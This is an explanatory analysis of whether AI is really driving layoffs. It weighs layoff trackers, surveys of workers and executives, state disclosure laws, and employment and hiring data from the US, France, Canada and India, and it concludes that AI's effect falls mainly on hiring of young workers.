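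By August, some executives were more careful about linking job cuts to AI. Etsy's chief executive said that 220 job cuts at the online marketplace "weren't driven by AI", although AI was changing the skills it needed. Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles that the company had cut in July. The headline on NDTV's website had called the Microsoft cuts AI-led, so a tracker that accepts press attributions could count them as AI layoffs despite the company's statement.

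This change in wording may be part of why Challenger's AI share fell from 33% in July to 7% in August, although the share recovered in November.

### What laid-off workers know

Gallup, a US polling firm, asked people unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for the layoff in their own words. In the first quarter of 2026, 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Only 6% of unemployed adults said they were out of work because of a layoff, so the 1% probably represents very few respondents.

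Gallup's 1% is often compared with the AI share in Challenger's count, which was 25% in March. But Challenger counts only announced cuts, a small part of all US layoffs. James and Pendell put the official March total at 1.9 million layoffs and discharges. The 15,341 cuts that employers attributed to AI that month were about 0.8% of that total, close to Gallup's figure.

The comparison is rough, because people often leave months after an announcement and the official figure includes dismissals for poor performance. Most of Gallup's respondents had lost their jobs during the previous year, when the AI total was lower. Even so, the Gallup figure makes it unlikely that AI was the openly stated reason for a large share of US layoffs, though it doesn't show that employers exaggerate.

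Workers may not know the real reason they lost their jobs, because employees cut in a reorganisation rarely see the analysis behind it. Many of Gallup's respondents mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell note that AI could have influenced those decisions.

A survey reported by People Matters used a different question and got very different results. In it, 66% of Gen Z respondents, 52% of millennials and 46% of Gen X workers believed that automation had contributed to their layoff, which is a much weaker claim than that it was the main cause. Much of this belief was suspicion. Among those whose employer had not explicitly mentioned AI, 39% of Gen Z, 31% of millennials and 25% of Gen X suspected that it had played a part. Neither survey can establish why the companies cut the jobs, because the respondents were not there when managers made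 the decision.

Gallup also found that tech workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Managers may have preferred to keep people who used AI, in which case AI use affected who lost their job without being the reason for the layoffs. Or people who rarely used it may have worked in roles that were at risk anyway.

### Executives who answered central banks

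Executives should know more about why jobs were cut than the people they dismiss. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their company over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

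The survey is well designed. It used four existing panels, three run by central banks and one by Macquarie University in Australia. In the US and UK, staff recruited executives by telephone to confirm their positions and did not pay them to respond. The samples covered a broad range of industries. Respondents had less reason to impress anyone than a chief executive on a call with investors.

The timing limits what the answers can show about 2026. The researchers collected them between November 2025 and January 2026, before Block's layoffs and the five months in which AI led Challenger's list of reasons. The three-year period also began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had AI systems that could have affected their headcount.

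The trackers also cover different companies. Duarte's list for 2026 has 37 employers, most of them very large. All 37 could be telling the truth about AI even if more than 90% of executives in a broad sample of businesses report no effect.

The same executives expected AI to have more effect over the next three years, reducing employment at their companies by an average of 0.7%, and by 1.2% in the US. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that the 0.7% average equals about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, the executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Fewer than 600,000 jobs would then be lost through layoffs and other means over the three years. Layoff trackers don't count unfilled vacancies, so they would miss most of the expected effect.

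Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a later US survey of 734 executives. On balance, companies expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to reduce routine clerical jobs more, while smaller ones expected to add more technical jobs. Large companies make most of the layoffs that reach the news, so people who rely on public announcements may overestimate AI's effect at the average employer.

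AI spending can also cause layoffs by taking money from other departments, and even a well-informed executive may then answer that AI had no effect. Suppose a retailer pays for new AI software by cutting every department's budget by 3%, and the head of marketing dismisses two people. They hear that their roles no longer exist, so they would tell Gallup that the reason was a restructuring. The finance director might tell a central bank that AI had no effect on employment, since no AI system does their work. Both answers would be honest, but the two people would still have their jobs if the retailer hadn't bought the software.

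### Where the "six in ten" figure comes from

The most widely repeated evidence that companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a company that runs a website for writing CVs. According to HR Dive, 59% said their company presented layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because this "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints.

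People Managing People reports that 17% said their company explicitly did this and 42% said it "somewhat" did. "Somewhat" could describe a company that cites both AI and financial reasons when both are true, which wouldn't be misleading. The share that clearly admitted to misleading people is therefore closer to 17% than to the combined 59%.

The question also combined layoffs with hiring slowdowns. A manager whose company had frozen hiring and blamed AI would be among the 59% even if the company had laid nobody off. Many hiring managers don't help decide what their company tells investors, so some were probably guessing at its motives.

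It is also unclear how many respondents were really hiring managers. *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* says that Resume.org ran an earlier survey, in September 2025, through the online survey service Pollfish. Resume.org screened those respondents for management-level jobs and knowledge of staffing plans, but such screening works only if people answer truthfully. If it used a similar panel in December, it faced the risk of impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives, according to Yotzov and colleagues.

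Resume.org's results also vary a lot with the wording. In September, 28% of companies said they had already replaced jobs with AI. In December, only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, according to *The Great Turnover* (2026). The true share can't have fallen by two-thirds in three months, so the difference must come from the questions or the samples.

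In February 2026 the company surveyed nearly 1,000 business leaders, and 51% said they would lay off workers that year because AI was consolidating or eliminating roles, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). Anyone who cites the 59% as evidence against the replacement view has no obvious reason to reject the 51%, which supports it.

Resume.org benefits from publicity about an unsettling job market, because worried workers update their CVs. Its survey is reasonable evidence that some managers know of AI washing at their own companies. It can't show how common the practice is, and it gives no estimate of how many jobs are involved, because a company with 20 employees counts as much as one with 20,000.

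### The box on New York's layoff notices

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from companies that file WARN notices. In March, the department added a checkbox to the form, where employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick it must name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation.

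This is more surprising if AI layoffs are common. If one in 20 of the companies had cut jobs because of AI and was willing to say so, the probability that all 160 would leave the box empty is 0.95 to the power of 160, or about 1 in 3,700. If the share was one in 100, the probability is 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20%. The empty boxes are therefore consistent with AI layoffs being rare, but hard to reconcile with such layoffs being common and employers reporting them freely.

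Employers may not be reporting AI-related layoffs freely. The department added the box without legislators changing the WARN Act itself, so some companies may wonder whether they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), however, call the box mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs, according to National Law Review.

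Companies also have a reason to leave the box unticked. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the HR software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI for a layoff, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A chief executive talking to shareholders can describe AI's role in a flattering way, but the form allows only a yes or a no. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), expects little from the checkbox without clear guidance on what counts.

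The result still gives some reason to doubt the public claims. If AI is as important to layoffs as some executives tell investors, at least a few of them should be willing to say so on an official form.

### Laws that ask for more detail

California will require employers to give much more detail than a ticked box. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The law applies when AI or other automation that replaces or automates jobs is the whole or a "substantial" cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer's notice must give the number, occupations and work locations of the affected jobs, the functions that AI will take over and the type of system involved. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

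Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text doesn't set one. Most California laws without their own date take effect on 1 January of the following year.

Earlier drafts would also have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show. Legislators removed that duty and kept only a requirement for a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028. Removing it is a significant loss if the executives in the central bank surveys are right that most of AI's effect will come through hiring.

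The penalties may also be too small to make a reluctant company disclose AI's role. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves them unchanged. The civil penalty for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day, so even if a court treated a missing AI disclosure as a complete failure to give 60 days' notice, that penalty would be at most $30,000.

Connecticut chose broader wording. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have had to state in WARN notices whether layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. A company like Meta, which cut jobs to offset its investments, could argue that AI had not replaced anyone and leave out California's AI section. In Connecticut, it would be harder to claim that the layoffs were unrelated to AI. Figures from the two states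 will therefore not be comparable, even if every employer answers honestly.

New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, whether or not they lay anyone off, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that legislators were still urging Hochul to act on the bill in early September. Annual reports could show where companies hired fewer people because of AI, which WARN notices can't.

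US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, under which companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the labour department. The department would publish the results. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. A national rule would give every state the same definition, but employers would still decide which of their layoffs met it.

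### Naming the work that changed

Readers can test an announcement by checking whether it names the work AI changes. Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data firm Lightcast say a company's AI plan should do this, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, recommends choosing a specific problem, deciding what success would look like and measuring the results against the old way of working. A plan that doesn't name the work it redesigns or the skills it builds looks much like ordinary cost-cutting.

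This was advice on planning AI projects, but it also applies to layoffs. If AI has replaced people, the company should be able to say which tasks those people did, how much of that work AI now does, and how the results compare.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its staff, in May 2025. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told employees that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and brings efficiencies in "both the front and back office", according to Founder Reports. Fortune reported that he also wanted to invest more in AI.

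These statements don't pass the test. The front and back office together are practically the whole company, so Kurtz did not identify any particular work. A flatter hiring curve is a reason to recruit fewer people, but it doesn't explain why CrowdStrike cut 500 existing employees. The plan to invest more in AI fits the cost explanation at least as well as the replacement one. CrowdStrike may have had detailed evidence that it didn't publish, but these reasons don't show whether AI was doing the work of those who left.

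The claims about the freight broker C.H. Robinson are much more specific. Founder Reports says its AI agents process orders, classify freight, book appointments and produce price quotes. A quote takes them 30 seconds and used to take a person 15 minutes. An outsider can check claims this specific against the company's headcount, which fell from about 17,400 in 2022 to 11,855 at the end of 2025.

Each automated quote saves C.H. Robinson 14.5 minutes, so about 166 quotes a week save the equivalent of one 40-hour job. It would take more than 900,000 automated quotes a week to explain the whole fall of about 5,500 jobs. Time saved on other automated tasks would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. But the fall is measured from 2022, before AI agents of this kind were in general use, so some of it probably has other causes. C.H. Robinson has a credible case that AI replaced some of its workers,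 but a much weaker case that AI explains the full reduction.

A company can also name the work correctly and be wrong about how well AI does it. Klarna specified the customer service work its assistant did, and it still had to start hiring people for that work again. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting vague claims than for confirming precise ones, and it can't detect AI's influence on a layoff that the company attributes to something else.

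## Whether the cuts show up in employment as a whole

Even if every company had given its true reasons, a list of layoffs couldn't show whether fewer people have jobs. Employers dismiss and hire people all the time, and 176,000 is small compared with that turnover. In March 2026, US employers alone laid off or discharged 1.9 million people and hired 5.5 million.

### Three days of US layoffs

These official figures come from a monthly survey of employers. In October, US employers made 5.4 million hires and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, and 3.3 million people quit, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The July figures in the table are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

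| Month in 2026 | US hires | US layoffs and discharges | Days of US layoffs that equal 176,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.9 |
| July | 5.1 million | 1.7 million | 3.2 |
| October | 5.4 million | 1.6 million | 3.4 |

The September stories reported that 176,000 people had lost their jobs worldwide in nearly nine months. US employers alone hired almost that many, about 174,000, on an average day in October. Even if all the cuts had been in the US, they would be only about 1% of the roughly 15 million layoffs and discharges there from January to September. The official count also includes dismissals for poor performance, but they can't account for a difference this large.

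US layoffs were also falling. There were 324,000 fewer in October than a year earlier, a drop nearly twice as large as the 176,000 reported cuts. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, put the layoff rate at 1% of employment, near its historic low. But the information sector, which includes software companies as well as telecoms and film studios, had 25,000 more layoffs in October than in September. That fits the news about technology companies, although one month's change in a small sector may not last.

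Total employment has been weaker than the layoff figures suggest. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. But the losses were mostly in work that a language model can't do. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of AI investment.

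The unemployment rate is low, at 4.0%, but it could stay low even if AI were making jobs harder to find, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, is more optimistic. He says the economy can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one.

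Job openings also show little sign of a collapse in office work. In October they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that Irwin counts among the most vulnerable to AI. Together these gains exceed the economy-wide rise of 214,000, so openings elsewhere must have fallen on balance. However, employers had not yet filled the new openings, and the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

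### How a large loss can disappear in the total

The US has about 159 million jobs, so severe losses in a small group can barely change the total. If a city with 40,000 software jobs lost 4,000 of them in three months, national employment would fall by less than 0.003%, but one in ten of the city's programmers would be looking for work, all applying for the same vacancies. Job losses from AI are likely to be concentrated in this way. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, the industries most exposed to it.

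Job losses can also fall mainly on one age group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

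From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

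The fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations is barely visible in total employment. These occupations had about 57% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022, so an 11% fall removed about 6% of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss was about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Over the same period, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

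Layoffs don't explain the gap either. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those AI barely affects. The difference was in hiring, so the best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people who were never hired, whom a layoff tracker doesn't count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite one contrary study, Hyman and colleagues (2026), which found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California.

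### How much of the gap is due to AI

The three economists call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Their checks support this caution. They compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then repeated the comparison controlling for other differences between the occupations.

| Difference held constant | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Margin of error (95%) |
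|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Higher interest rates and remote work change the result only slightly. Education halves it, and the remaining gap is small enough to be chance.

How to interpret this depends on why education matters. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the 17.9 points overstate AI's effect. But language models may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. AI would then affect jobs that need a degree most, and holding education constant would remove part of the real effect. The payroll records can't settle which explanation is right, although the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests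 the problem isn't limited to graduates.

The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. But by November 2022, exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. It also continued long after interest rates had peaked.

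The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude mostly hand over a task or work on it together with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mainly use Claude as an aid. Neither a rise in interest rates nor a general surplus of graduates would produce that pattern.

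Even so, the 19% shouldn't be applied to the whole country. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says the difference between the ADP data and the surveys is mostly in education, health care and public administration.

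### Jobs lost through hiring

Small changes in hiring can affect more people than large layoffs do. If US employers hired 1% fewer people than they did in October, about 54,000 fewer people would get jobs each month. Over nine months that would be 486,000 people, nearly three times the 176,000 reported job cuts. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected most of AI's effect on employment to come through reduced hiring.

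Several studies have found this pattern inside companies. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms, and identified firms adopting generative AI by their job adverts for people to implement it. Junior employment at those firms fell sharply compared with other firms because hiring slowed, while senior employment hardly changed.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't isolates AI's effect better than comparing occupations does. But companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company that already planned to employ fewer junior workers may be more likely to advertise for AI specialists, and its junior hiring would have fallen anyway.

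Comparing jobs within the same employer avoids part of this problem, since a fall in sales or a new chief executive affects the whole company. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) did this and found that early-career employment fell after 2022 in both the US and the European Union, with larger relative declines in more exposed groups. A study of Sweden's entire workforce, using official records up to June 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% compared with less exposed occupations at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Magnus Lodefalk, an economist on the study, thinks generative AI is part of the reason. The researchers attributed the overall fall in Swedish job adverts mainly to a weaker economy.

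### France and Canada

The French evidence is especially useful because it covers hiring, departures and total headcount. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combines official records of people starting and leaving jobs with the central bank's survey of how companies use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main numbers for people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts.

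| Change from November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators, journalists and word-processing operators, now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. Over nine months that is about 56,000, equal to nearly a third of the 176,000 job cuts counted worldwide, from one age group in one country. AI can't explain the whole drop, because hiring also fell in jobs it barely affects. If the 75,000 corresponds to the whole 28% fall, a general slowdown of 7.5% would account for about 20,000 of it and leave about 55,000 unexplained.

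But employment falls by less than hiring does when fewer workers also leave. Suppose employers in the exposed occupations used to hire 100 young people a month and lose 100. After the changes in the table, they would hire 72 and lose 77. The number of jobs would fall by five a month, even though hiring had fallen by 28. When workers stay, employers have fewer vacancies to fill.

This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that use AI intensively and other companies. There could still be an effect too small to detect in their data. People already in work have so far been fairly safe, but those looking for their first permanent job have found far fewer openings.

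Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, including in jobs with little exposure to AI. Someone who looked only at young programmers could easily have blamed AI for a broader slowdown.

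The Canadian result contradicts the others less than it seems to. Hiring also fell in the French occupations least exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that US hiring and departures have both slowed for every age group since 2022. All three countries have had a general slowdown that hurts newcomers most. The findings differ on how much AI has added to it, and the answer may vary by country. DG Trésor concluded in June that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and companies' use of AI was still modest. AI may also create jobs by making workers more productive and raising demand for what they produce.

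### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for a fall in total employment because companies adopted chatbots there early. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

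That is a net loss across a whole occupation, but a slow one, at about 2% a year. Many agents leave within a year or two, so a call centre could easily shrink at this rate without layoffs. If 300 of its 1,000 agents leave in a year and it hires 280, its headcount falls by 2%.

The loss may still hurt the people involved. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

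Revelio's figures show that the decline coincided with the arrival of chatbots, but not that the chatbots caused it. Companies had also been moving customers to websites and apps for years. The industry has kept growing in the Philippines, one of its main centres. Call centres and other outsourcing firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association's count, reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Work may have moved there from richer countries even as AI reduced the total.

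The effect within the occupation also depends on age. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, used the ADP records to follow US customer service representatives. The number of young representatives fell, while employment of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. If AI were simply replacing representatives, older workers should have lost jobs too. Companies may find experienced agents more useful for the difficult complaints that AI passes on, or they may have stopped hiring and let the existing staff grow older.

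### India

India has no official monthly count of layoffs like the US one, so Indian readers of the September stories had little to compare the 176,000 with. By one count for 2026, over 18,000 technology jobs were cut in India, about a tenth of the worldwide figure. India's technology industry employs more than 5 million people, so these cuts are less than 0.4% of its jobs.

Most of those cuts may have been at one US company, Oracle, which press reports say cut about 12,000 jobs in India. If the Indian count includes them all, the rest of the industry cut only about 6,000 jobs. The 12,000 would be nearly half of the 25,254 cuts that TradingPlatforms listed for Oracle worldwide, yet the website attributed only 2,057 layoffs to India in April. Either its list recorded Oracle's Indian cuts under the United States or the press figure is much too high.

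Cognizant's planned cuts alone could add more than 10,000 to the count of 18,000. NDTV's figure of 12,000 for TCS, India's largest IT company, was the number of job cuts TCS announced in July 2025, about 2% of its staff. Its headcount fell by much more, from about 608,000 in March 2025 to about 584,500 a year later. Neither number belongs in a total of layoffs for 2026, because TCS announced the plan in 2025 and the fall in headcount is a net change over 12 months that were mostly in 2025. TCS may have dismissed more than 23,000 people and hired others, or it may have left many posts empty when people resigned.

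Net headcount is a better guide to the state of the industry than the layoff count, and it gives more reason for concern. Combined headcount at TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro fell by 9,100 between April and June 2026, about 0.65% of their roughly 1.4 million staff. In the same quarter of 2025 they reported a combined gain of about 4,900, far smaller than the 22,622 in NDTV's opinion piece.

The four companies could have shrunk that much just by hiring less. If 13% of their staff leave in a year, an ordinary rate for Indian IT, about 45,000 people leave every quarter. The companies could then have hired more than 36,000 people and still ended the quarter with 9,100 fewer employees. A year earlier, at the same departure rate, they would have hired about 50,000. Under these assumptions, hiring fell by more than 25%, and young engineers would have been affected most because these companies traditionally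 recruit heavily from colleges.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Indian IT companies do much of their work for clients in the US and Europe. When an American bank orders less software, its Indian supplier needs fewer engineers, whether the bank is short of money or is using AI to write the code itself. AI could therefore reduce employment in India even if no Indian company used it to replace staff, and job losses caused by weak demand abroad could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

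The Indian data therefore don't support the alarming headlines about mass layoffs. Known cuts affect a very small share of technology workers, and technology is a small part of a workforce of more than 500 million. Recruitment is a better reason for alarm, because graduates probably have a worse chance of joining TCS or Infosys now than in 2025.
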